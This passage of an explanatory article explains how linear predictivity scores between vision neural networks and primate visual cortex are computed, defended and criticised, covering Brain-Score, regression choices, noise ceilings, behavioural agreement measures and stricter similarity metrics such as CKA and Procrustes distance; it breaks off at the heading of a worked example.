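# Linear predictivity as a measure of similarity between neural networks and brains, and how well it follows behaviour

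## How a linear predictivity score is computed

Linear predictivity measures how well weighted sums of one system's internal responses predict another system's internal responses. In computational neuroscience, the first system is usually an artificial neural network and the second is a region of an animal's or a person's brain. Researchers present the same images to both, fit a linear regression that predicts the brain's responses from the network's on most of those images, and test its predictions on the rest. The better the predictions, the better the network counts as a model of that region. Researchers also use the same calculation to compare two networks.

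The method took hold in 2014, when Dan Yamins and colleagues in James DiCarlo's laboratory used regression to compare image-classifying networks with recordings from single cells in the visual cortex, as the explainer *How can a neural network be like the brain?* recounts. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned the comparison into a public benchmark. Anyone can submit a network and get a score for each of several visual areas and another for behaviour. Most of the steps below follow Brain-Score's procedure, which is the usual point of reference.

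### Activations and recordings

A neural network for vision is a stack of layers, each made of many units. The network receives an image as pixel values. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the outputs of earlier layers, and the last layer produces a score for each category. Most networks in this literature were trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Their training used no brain data.

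Experimenters measure brain responses with electrodes or functional MRI (fMRI). Electrodes in a monkey's cortex pick up electrical spikes, which experimenters count to get a firing rate. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain many cells. Below, "neuron" means whichever unit the instrument measures, whether a cell, an electrode site or a voxel. The areas of interest are V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), which lie in that order along the ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition in primates.

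Linear predictivity uses regression because nothing marks a particular network unit as the counterpart of a particular recording site. One layer of a network can have a million activations, while a good IT dataset has fewer than two hundred sites, and those sites are a small, haphazard sample of the area. Matching is hard even between two brains. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite the difficulty of pairing recording units across people as a reason researchers fit a separate map for each person. Regression avoids one-to-one matching by letting each neuron correspond to a weighted mixture of all the units in a layer, with the weights estimated from data.

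### From images to two matrices

Najib Majaj and colleagues collected the recordings behind Brain-Score's V4 and IT scores from two macaque monkeys, each with one electrode array in V4 and two in IT. The 2,560 greyscale images each show one of 64 objects, from faces to tables, at a random position, size and pose on a natural background. The monkeys watched passively. Each image stayed up for 100 milliseconds and came back about 50 times in the course of the experiment. Schrimpf and colleagues take the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appears, and average again over the repeats. That leaves one number per image and site, for 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. (Anything the neurons do with timing inside that window drops out here.)

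The IT data thus form a matrix $Y$ with 2,560 rows, one per image, and 168 columns, one per site. The network's activations in one layer for the same images form a matrix $X$, which also has 2,560 rows but has one column per unit. Each row refers to the same image in both matrices, but the columns of $X$ do not correspond to the columns of $Y$. The datasets for V1 and V2 are smaller. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) describes benchmarks with 315 texture images, 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2.

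Researchers then match each brain area to a layer of the network, usually by trying every layer and keeping the best. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, did this for ordinary networks, but not for their own CORnet-S, which has four blocks designed to stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT. The best layers for earlier brain areas tend to come earlier in the network. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, for instance, layers in the first half of a network predicted V4 better than later layers did, and later layers predicted IT better. The match can be coarse, though. In the network that Berrios and Deza (2022), in *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, entered in a Brain-Score competition, the same layer stood for V1, V2 and V4.

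Choosing a network's best layer using the same data that provide its score inflates the score somewhat. Gokce and Schrimpf reused their data in this way, then compared their results with those on data that Brain-Score keeps private, and the two correlated almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the selection barely changes how networks rank, but weaker evidence about the level of their scores, because raising every score by the same amount would not change the correlation.

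Even one layer produces a very wide matrix of activations, so most pipelines reduce the number of columns. Brain-Score uses principal components analysis to keep the 1,000 directions along which a layer's activations vary most. It computes these directions from the network's responses to 1,000 separate ImageNet images, so the projection does not depend on how the benchmark images are split into training and test sets. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, instead used random projection, which replaces the activations with 6,862 random weighted sums of them and roughly preserves the distances between images. They chose it because it does not depend on the image set, and they wanted to study the effect of the image set, among other things.

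### Fitting the map

The model for a single neuron is $y = Xw + \varepsilon$, where $y$ is its column of responses, $w$ a list of weights and $\varepsilon$ noise. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training images. With more features than images this breaks down, because infinitely many choices of $w$ then reproduce the training responses exactly, noise and all, and many of them predict new images badly. Ridge regression deals with the problem by adding a penalty on large weights:

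$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \lVert X\beta - Y\rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta\rVert_F^2$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ contain only the rows for training images, $\beta$ has one column of weights per neuron, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are sums over neurons, so the problem falls apart into separate regressions, and no neuron's weights depend on which others happened to be near an electrode. The solution has two equivalent forms:

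$$\hat{\beta} = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}X^\top Y = X^\top (XX^\top + \alpha I)^{-1}Y$$

The left-hand form requires inverting a matrix with one row and column per feature, while the right-hand form requires inverting one with a row and column per training image. With a million features and about a thousand images, only the right-hand form is practical. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) used it in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, which allowed them to skip the shrinking step and use every activation.

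The penalty shrinks the least-squares fit most along directions in which the network's activations vary least. If the training data have total squared size $\lambda$ along a direction in activation space, ridge regression keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ of the fit along that direction, which is close to 1 when $\lambda$ is much larger than $\alpha$ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. A network may therefore contain exactly the information that a neuron carries and still predict the neuron poorly, if that information lies along directions of small variance.

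Han and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100 and chose among them using a further round of cross-validation within the training images. Canatar and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, which is practically ordinary least squares. They justify this on the grounds that regressions with far more features than images tend to avoid overfitting anyway, as if they had a penalty.

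Brain-Score took a different route, partial least squares (PLS), which limits the number of directions the regression may use instead of the size of the weights. For a single neuron it goes as follows, with all variables centred on zero:

1. Compute the covariance of every feature with the neuron's response over the training images.
2. Use those covariances as weights to add the features up into one new variable, called a component.
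3. Regress the neuron's response on the component.
4. Subtract from the features whatever the component accounts for, and start again with the remainder.

Brain-Score stops after 25 components. Unlike principal components, PLS components depend on the neuron's response, so a direction of modest variance can come in early if the response follows it closely. *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, which applied PLS to single cells, similarly describes components as combinations that reflect both the variance among the predictors and their correlation with the response. Schrimpf and colleagues chose PLS because they found standard regression slow with so many features and not robust enough, and because the 2014 work had set a precedent. Keeping every component gives the same answer as ordinary least squares, so the limit of 25 has roughly the same role as $\alpha$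 in ridge regression.

The two methods rank networks similarly. Canatar and colleagues scored the same layers with both, and the squared correlations on test images agreed strongly in all four visual areas. Limiting the number of components does reduce the variance explained where the data are clean. *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Perceptual and Neural Responses to Natural Objects* compared PLS with five components against plain regression on all 66 of its stimulus features. Plain regression explained slightly more variance in much of high-level visual cortex, while PLS did better outside the visual regions, where responses are noisier and an unrestricted fit overfits more.

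### Testing on held-out images

A fit on training images says little by itself, since enough features can fit anything. The score comes from images that played no part in the regression. Kubilius and colleagues divide the 2,560 images into ten parts with a similar mix of objects in each, fit the weights on nine parts (2,304 images), predict the responses to the other 256, and rotate until every part has served as the test. For each neuron they then compute the Pearson correlation between measured responses $y_i$ and predicted responses $\hat{y}_i$ over the test images:

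$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})(\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that predictions rise and fall in perfect proportion to the responses, and 0 means no linear relation. Scale and offset don't affect the correlation, so predictions that are all exactly double the responses still give $r = 1$.

### The noise ceiling

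A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. Averaging over repeats reduces this variation but does not eliminate it, so even a perfect model of the neuron would score below $r = 1$. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect model would reach. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, warn that such a model can look poor when trial-to-trial variability is large.

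Treat the measured average as a true signal plus leftover noise. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of the signal across images, $\sigma_\eta^2$ the noise variance of a single presentation, and $n$ the number of presentations. The correlation between the signal and the measured average is then

$$NC = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

The noise ceiling is the square root of the signal's share of the total variance, as *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) also derives. Experimenters can't observe the signal directly, so they estimate its share from repeated presentations of each image. They split the presentations at random into two halves, average the responses in each half, and correlate the two averages across images. Each half has fewer presentations, so its average is noisier than the full average. To adjust for this, they apply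 the Spearman–Brown correction, which converts the correlation $\rho$ between halves into the reliability of the full average, $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability.

Suppose the two halves for some IT neuron correlate at 0.47. The correction gives a reliability of 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so no model can be expected to correlate with this neuron's averaged response above 0.8. A network with a raw correlation of 0.48 gets a corrected score of 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.60. Squaring this gives 0.36, so the network explains 36% of the variance that any model could explain. If the experimenters collected four times as many presentations, the noise variance in the average would fall to a quarter, the ceiling would rise to about 0.94, and the same network's raw correlation would rise to about 0.56. The corrected score would stay at 0.60, as intended.

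The highest correlation a model can reach is the square root of the reliability. Reliability is the correlation between two noisy averages, but a model's prediction has no measurement noise, so it can correlate with the data better than a second noisy measurement would. Van Bree and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* and concluded that the most common interpretation mistakes the reliability itself for the ceiling. In the example, this mistake would put the ceiling at 0.64 instead of 0.80 and raise the corrected score from 0.60 to 0.75, a larger difference than that between many competing networks.

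Even when calculated correctly, the noise ceiling is still an estimate. Maier and colleagues showed that the split-half ceiling is too low on average when the underlying response changes between presentations, for example because the subject has grown familiar with an image or because the "repeats" come from different people. Scores divided by that ceiling are then too high. The error shrinks with more repeats, so it should matter less with 50 presentations than with three or four, though their tests covered fMRI and EEG but not implanted electrodes. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the corrected one.

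### One number per area, and rival conventions

The last step is to reduce the list of scores, one per neuron, to a single figure. Brain-Score takes the median over neurons, because the values are not normally distributed, and then the mean over the train–test splits. Maier and colleagues describe the general method as dividing each neuron's score by its own ceiling and taking the mean. The median and mean can differ. For example, corrected scores of 0.10, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 have a median of 0.60 and a mean of 0.52. When Canatar and colleagues reproduced the Brain-Score analysis, they instead divided the median correlation by the median ceiling. Kubilius and colleagues define their neural score as the median raw $r$, without dividing by a ceiling. Any single figure also hides how much the scores vary between neurons, so *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model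 of cortical area V2* (2023) compares networks on each of the 103 V2 neurons separately.

Squaring causes more confusion than averaging. Some papers report $r$ and others $r^2$, so 0.60 in one table and 0.36 in another may describe the same fit. *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a model that predicts fMRI responses to films, reports a corrected correlation of 0.54, averaged over the brain, and describes this as 54% of the explainable variance. Squaring the correlation gives about 29%. A capital $R^2$ usually means one minus the squared error as a fraction of the variance. Unlike $r^2$, it is lower when predictions have the wrong scale. The predictions in the earlier example, which were twice too large and had $r = 1$, would have an $R^2$ of 0 if their mean were correct.

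Berrios and Deza list results from the 2022 Brain-Score competition that give a sense of typical values. Raw pixels, used as if they were a network's activations, scored 0.035 for IT. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 0.447, and their own entry, which came second overall, scored 0.531. Later sections discuss how much such scores depend on the choices just described.

### What "behaviour" means here

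Behaviour in this literature nearly always means decisions about which object an image shows. People report their decision by pressing a key, but a network needs a readout, a linear classifier that turns its activations into a choice. Networks trained on ImageNet already have one as their last layer. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used that layer and averaged the probabilities for fine-grained classes, such as all the breeds of dog, to get answers in the 16 everyday categories that its human subjects chose from. Brain-Score instead trains a new readout on 2,160 labelled images and tests it on 240 others. In both cases, the network's measured behaviour depends on the readout as well as the activations.

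The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of images a system gets right. It is also the least informative for this purpose, since two systems can both score 80% and fail on entirely different images.

A confusion matrix gives more detail than accuracy. It has a row for each true category and a column for each answer, and each cell counts how often that category received that answer, such as how often cats were classified as dogs. Two systems with the same accuracy can have very different matrices. But Geirhos and colleagues object that the matrix pools over images. If two systems each mistake ten cats out of a hundred for dogs, that cell is the same in both matrices, even if they never mistook the same cat for a dog.

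Agreement image by image closes that gap, and it takes two main forms. Brain-Score's behavioural measure is graded. For the human data, 1,472 people viewed an image for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects, the correct one and one of 23 distractors. Schrimpf and colleagues turn the answers into a table of how well people discriminated the object in each of the 240 images from each distractor, and they build the same table for the network from its readout's probabilities. In each table, they then subtract the average for each pair of objects, so a network gets no credit for reflecting only that dogs are harder to tell from bears than from zebras. The score is the correlation between the two tables, corrected for noise in the human data. Because people make mistakes, a network that is right about every image does not get a perfect score.

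The other form needs only right and wrong answers. Geirhos and colleagues call it error consistency and compute it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. If two systems have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a fraction $c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ of the images. Kappa compares the observed fraction $c_{obs}$ with this expectation:

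$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Take two systems that each get 80 out of 100 images right, so that $c_{exp} = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. Their accuracies leave kappa almost entirely open:

| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the fraction of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. Living subjects are far from 1 on this scale. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping, pairs of human observers averaged 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. *Quantifying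 task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports 0.22 between two monkeys on a dataset of neural recordings.

Kappa counts two systems as agreeing when both are wrong, even if one answers "truck" and the other "owl". Klein and colleagues also show that it removes only part of the contribution of accuracy, although *More Accurate, Less Human* treats that contribution as removed. If one system is right on 95 images in 100 and the other on 60, kappa cannot exceed about 0.15 however much their errors overlap, because the first system makes too few errors to match the second's. If both systems are perfect, kappa is undefined. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval at 400 images was still about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the size of the difference between humans and machines reported in earlier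 work.

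## The case for linear prediction

James DiCarlo, Dan Yamins, Martin Schrimpf and their collaborators, who did the most to make linear predictivity a standard score, wanted working models of the visual system. By 2014 neuroscientists could predict fairly well how strongly individual V1 neurons would respond to a new image, but had much less success with V4 and IT. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) judged models of these higher areas by the same standard as models of V1, namely how well they predict neurons' responses to images not used in fitting.

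That standard rules out many theories, such as the theory that some IT neurons "prefer faces", which doesn't predict a neuron's firing rate for a particular face at a particular angle against a particular background. A network with a fitted regression predicts these rates, and experimenters can check the predictions.

### Why fit a map, and why a linear one

Some fitting is almost always necessary, as Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond linear regression*. Theories often predict the direction of an effect but not its size, recordings are noisy or indirect, and anatomy does not show which of a person's neurons will respond to faces. Anatomy also does not show which neurons correspond in two monkeys, so a test that required exact counterparts could reject one monkey's IT as a model of another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) therefore proposes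 choosing the map from the strictest class of functions that still predicts one animal's responses accurately from another's.

A linear map can only take weighted sums of a network's activations, so if it predicts IT well from a layer, the network must already have done most of the nonlinear processing that separates IT responses from pixels. The near-zero IT score for raw pixels in the 2022 Brain-Score competition supports this, since the regression could not make up for the missing processing. By contrast, a sufficiently flexible map could compute a late layer's features from an early layer's, so it could not show which layer is the better model of IT. Linear maps also need relatively little data and computing, which Ivanova and colleagues count among the main reasons for their popularity.

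### Reading IT with weighted sums

Another argument for linear prediction is that later brain areas may read IT by taking weighted sums of its firing rates. If they do, the animal can use the information that a linear map can extract from IT. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, the study that supplied Brain-Score's V4 and IT recordings.

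They showed 5,760 images to 104 people, each for 100 milliseconds. Depending on the task, people chose among eight categories, eight cars or eight faces. The objects varied in position, size and pose at three levels of difficulty. With 24 targets and three levels this makes 72 tests, and Majaj and colleagues dropped eight face tests on which people were guessing. For each of the remaining 64 they computed $d'$, which measures how well people tell a target from the alternatives:

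$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$Z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 5 means near-perfect performance, and 0.5 corresponds to about 60% correct where chance is 50%. People averaged 3.46 on categories, 1.49 on cars and 0.50 on faces.

Majaj and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 of two macaques. For each target, they trained a linear classifier on the firing rates to separate that target from the other seven, using the correct labels and no human answers. They then compared the outputs of the eight classifiers to choose a target for each image not used in training. To test whether the classifiers did poorly on the same tests as people, they computed a rank correlation across the 64 values of $d'$. A typical individual correlated at 0.929 with the pooled human data, with a range of roughly 0.88 to 0.96. Classifiers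 using 128 IT sites fell within that range.

No classifier reading V4 matched the human pattern of performance. V4 did worse than people when objects varied a lot in position and pose, and better than people on some tests where they hardly varied, so adding neurons could not fix the pattern. The mismatch also did not arise because V4 neurons respond to only a small part of the image. On a separate set of 32 tests with every object centred, IT correlated with people at 0.868, close to the human figure of 0.887, while V4 correlated at −0.196.

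Matching the human level of performance takes far more neurons than matching its pattern. By extrapolation, 529 sites would be enough, but each site pools several neurons and its response is averaged over about 50 presentations of an image, while a person sees the image once. Majaj and colleagues estimate that using single neurons would double the number needed and using single presentations would multiply it by 60, giving about 60,000 neurons. That figure is plausible, since around 10 million neurons project out of IT.

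This is good evidence that linear readout of IT is *sufficient* to account for the pattern of human accuracy across tasks. It is weaker evidence about individual decisions, because each $d'$ averages over many images. The comparison also assumes that monkeys and people behave alike. The researchers note that they have not ruled out more elaborate codes.

The result also concerns a different map from the one in the score. Majaj and colleagues go from IT to a decision, while linear predictivity goes from a network to IT. Ivanova and colleagues note that the readout argument, taken alone, supports only the first kind. The two do connect if one chains them together. Write IT's responses as $Y = XB + E$, where $X$ holds the network's activations, $B$ the fitted weights and $E$ whatever the fit misses. If a later area decides on the basis of $Yw$, then

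$$Yw = X(Bw) + Ew$$

If the fit were perfect, $E$ would be zero and the weights $Bw$ would extract the animal's decisions from the network, including the mistakes. Yamins and colleagues make this point more loosely, writing that a model with perfect predictivity must perform well because IT does. But real fits leave a large $E$, and a median score over neurons is a poor guide to how much $Ew$ affects the decision between a cat and a dog. Even a perfect fit would show only that a suitable readout exists, and the network's own last layer may use a different one.

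### Networks that recognise objects better predict IT better

Yamins and colleagues asked whether, conversely, a network that performs well also predicts IT. They generated thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, with one to three layers and 57 adjustable parameters. These parameters set properties such as the number of layers and the size of the filters, while the filter weights were drawn at random. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to sort 5,760 images into eight categories and separately used regression to predict the responses of 168 IT sites.

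Accuracy and IT predictivity correlated at 0.55 across 2,016 randomly chosen networks, and at 0.78 across 2,043 networks from a search for high accuracy, although the search used no neural data. No single design parameter correlated with IT predictivity nearly as strongly as accuracy did.

A third search, over 1,876 networks, selected directly for high IT predictivity. The networks it selected were less accurate than the most accurate networks from the second search, which predicted IT just as well. So even in the founding study, accuracy was a better guide to IT predictivity than the reverse.

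Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network, called HMO after their search procedure, hierarchical modular optimization. They chose its design using objects and backgrounds that did not appear in the test images. HMO matched the IT sites' accuracy on the recognition task. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model they tried. That percentage is a squared correlation, so it corresponds to a corrected $r$ of about 0.70. The layer below the top predicted V4 best, at 51.7%, against 34.1% for the best comparison model.

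Yamins and colleagues tested whether category information alone could explain how well HMO predicts IT neurons. They compared HMO with a hypothetical observer that has perfect access to every category label. The observer predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than HMO did, so the network was capturing something beyond the labels. They also fitted the regression on half of the categories and tested it on the other half. The predicted responses still reproduced much of IT's representational geometry, the pattern of distances between its responses to different images.

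Support came the same year from a method that does not regress onto individual neurons. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared the representational geometry of 37 models with that of human IT, measured with fMRI, and monkey IT, measured with electrodes. Models that categorised better were again more similar to IT, in that they grouped images by category more strongly.

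Both results are correlations across particular collections of models, and Yamins and colleagues claim theirs only for models in a "biologically appropriate" class. In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues compared a wide range of modern networks for Brain-Score and found that the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the combined score weakened once networks reached about 70% accuracy, an early sign of the saturation discussed later.

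### From predicting neurons to driving them

Held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo ran a harder test in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, using a model to design images that would push V4 neurons to high firing rates.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the data, describes the procedure. The experimenters recorded from V4 in three macaques and built a predictive model of each site from the internal activity of AlexNet. They then optimised pixels to find patterns that the model predicted would drive that site strongly. The resulting synthetic patterns were quite unlike the pictures of everyday objects in the ordinary image set. The final step is to show the new images to the animal and compare the measured responses with the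 predicted ones. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* reports that the two match in experiments of this kind.

Defenders value this result because a regression that had only learned regularities in one image set would probably fail on images so different from that set. The result is also a practical achievement, since experimenters can raise the activity of chosen neurons using only light on the retina. But success with one model does not show that the score can identify which models will succeed, and a later section describes models that fit equally well but differ in how well they can be used to control neurons.

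### One model for all the data

A single dataset is a weak test of a model, because many wrong models can fit it. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) also argue that vision scientists had for decades built separate models for separate phenomena, such as edges in V1, texture in V2 or faces in IT, hoping that somebody would eventually combine them. To address both problems, they propose testing complete models against all of these phenomena at once.

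To enter, a model must meet three conditions. First, it must take pixels as input, so that any experiment with images can be run on it. Second, it must be made of artificial neurons, and its builder must commit in advance to which part corresponds to which brain area. Third, it must be able to attempt the tasks that the human or animal subjects performed. These commitments are meant to make the model falsifiable. For example, if the builder has said that layer 9 corresponds to IT, a bad prediction of IT counts against the model.

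Public scores encourage modellers to overfit to the benchmark. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest limiting how often anyone can submit, using cross-validation, and continually adding new benchmarks. They say that a model which keeps passing new tests has "overfit" the whole domain, which is what they want. This defence depends on the supply of new tests. Brain-Score had six scored benchmarks in 2020, and in talk slides from September 2025 Schrimpf put the number at more than 100.

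The benchmarks have included behaviour from the start. Under the proposal, a good model must do well on *all* of them, so linear predictivity never had to stand in for behaviour, and a network with a high IT score and a poor behavioural score is an unfinished model. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the neural score doesn't track behaviour, but it is a weaker defence of the overall score. Brain-Score weighted every benchmark equally, a choice that Schrimpf and colleagues describe as neutral and open to revision, and an equal-weighted average lets a network rise in the ranking by improving its neural fit without improving its behavioural score.

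### Fitting the map to the goal

Some of the same people have questioned whether the map should be linear. *Beyond linear regression*, which Schrimpf co-wrote, argues mainly that researchers use fitted maps for several purposes, few of which require linearity.

| Goal | What it requires of the map |
|---|---|
| Find out whether an area carries some information at all | Anything that predicts new data better than chance |
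| Decide which of several networks or layers fits best | Limited flexibility, for which a linear map often serves |
| Simulate experiments on a computer | Whatever predicts best, ideally close to the noise ceiling |
| Interpret the weight on each feature | A linear map, preferably with few non-zero weights, and features one can name |
| Test a hypothesis about how two sets of responses correspond | The form that the hypothesis specifies |
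| Imitate how a later brain area reads this one | Probably few inputs and some nonlinearity |

Linear predictivity as used in Brain-Score belongs in the second row, where the argument for linearity is that it limits the map's flexibility. Ivanova and colleagues think researchers should measure flexibility directly. Two possible measures are description length, the amount of information needed to specify the fitted map, and sample complexity, the number of training images a map needs to reach a given accuracy. If two networks predict IT equally well but one needs a much simpler map, that network may be the better model, and the usual score would not show the difference.

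They are also cautious about the readout argument. Real neurons probably read from a small selection of inputs and combine them nonlinearly, while ridge regression spreads weight over everything available. A linear map can therefore miss nonlinear combinations that neurons compute, while also using inputs they ignore. In their fMRI example of the second problem, a linear classifier can decode a line's tilt from V1 voxels partly because of large-scale biases in how V1 maps the visual field. These biases are distinct from the fine columns of neurons that compute orientation, and V1's own neurons may not use the information they carry.

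### Prediction without similarity

The main objection is that a model can be useful for predicting a system without being similar to it. A tide table, for example, gives the time of high water but contains nothing that corresponds to the moon. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) traces the point to the philosopher Carl Craver, who distinguished models that describe a phenomenon from models that explain it by identifying the parts and activities that produce it. Craver and Kaplan later formally required an explanatory model to map onto the mechanism to some extent, not just get the inputs and outputs right.

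Defenders have two replies. The first is that the networks do map onto the mechanism, at a suitable level of abstraction. Cao and Yamins (2024) revised the requirement so that a model may leave out detail as long as it keeps the features that cause the phenomenon, and they offer deep convolutional networks as a model of the ventral stream that meets it. HMO's prediction of V4 supports this reply, because its middle layers predicted V4 better than its top layer did, even though nobody used V4 recordings to shape them. A tide table also predicts well, but it has no intermediate stages that could match those of the mechanism. However, the evidence for the networks' correspondence is itself linear predictivity, so someone who doubts that the score detects shared mechanisms has little reason to accept it.

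The other, practical reply is that a model can be useful before anyone understands how it works. Schrimpf and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that Kepler's laws of planetary motion came more than 80 years before Newton explained them, and they expect accurate models of the brain to come before the theory too. Such models could be used to choose experiments, or to find patterns of electrical stimulation that would restore some sight to a blind person. A member of Bashivan's team made the same case in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

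That is true, but usefulness doesn't require similarity, so the objection largely stands. Brain-Score began with a stronger claim. In 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues wrote that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. Linear predictivity can support that claim only if a network with the wrong mechanism scores worse than one with the right mechanism, even after a regression fitted to thousands of images has compensated for what it can.

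## The case for measures that allow less fitting

Some researchers prefer measures that allow less fitting, because fitting can hide differences between a network and a brain. They compare the two sets of responses almost unchanged, allowing only adjustments they consider meaningless, such as renumbering the units. If an adjustment never changes a measure's score, the measure is *invariant* to it. Linear regression is invariant to many adjustments, and researchers disagree about how many of these should count as real differences.

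### From loose to strict

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the response matrices of any two systems, laid out as before, with every column centred on zero. In its plainest form, with no penalty and no held-out images, a regression from $X$ explains this share of the variance in $Y$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

The columns of $Q_X$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space as the columns of $X$. The score depends on $X$ only through that space, so stretching, shearing or mixing the units of $X$ with any invertible linear map doesn't change the score.

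Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) extends this freedom to both systems. It finds the weighted sum of $X$'s units and the weighted sum of $Y$'s units that correlate most highly, then the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the smaller system, with $p$ units, runs out. A common summary is the mean squared correlation over the pairs:

$$R^2_{CCA} = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p}$$

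Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the responses themselves where CCA uses $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$. In its linear version,

$$CKA = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ is a table of the dot products between the responses to each pair of stimuli. An entry is large when the system responds to both stimuli strongly and in the same way. CKA is the cosine of the angle between $X$'s table and $Y$'s. Rotating all the responses together doesn't change any dot product, and multiplying them all by one constant doesn't change the angle, but stretching one direction more than another changes the score.

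Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the version most familiar to neuroscientists. One computes a distance $d_{ij}$ between the responses to each pair of stimuli, separately in each system, and then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$RSA = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\left(d^X_{ij},\, d^Y_{ij}\right)$$

With Euclidean distances, RSA ignores rotation and uniform scaling just as CKA does. Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* (2026), points out that researchers routinely treat the two as separate tools although they are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. (One popular distance, one minus the correlation between two response patterns, is an exception. It first subtracts each pattern's average over units, and that average changes when the axes rotate.)

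The Procrustes distance rotates one set of responses onto the other and measures what is left over. After scaling both matrices so that their squared entries sum to 1,

$$d = \min_{Q}\, \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second expression also works when the systems have different numbers of units.

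All of these measures let the axes turn, so none of them registers what any individual unit responds to. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, propose a measure that does. If both systems have $N$ units, it pairs them off one to one so as to make the average correlation between partners as high as possible. If the numbers differ, units split themselves among several partners:

$$s = \max_{P}\, \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, x_i^\top y_j$$

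$x_i$ and $y_j$ are the units' responses, centred and scaled to length one, so $x_i^\top y_j$ is a correlation. The entries of $P$ are never negative, each row sums to $1/N_X$ and each column to $1/N_Y$, so every unit in a system has an equal share of the match. The score does not depend on the order of the units. Scaling also removes differences in how strongly the units respond, which a companion distance keeps.

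### A worked example

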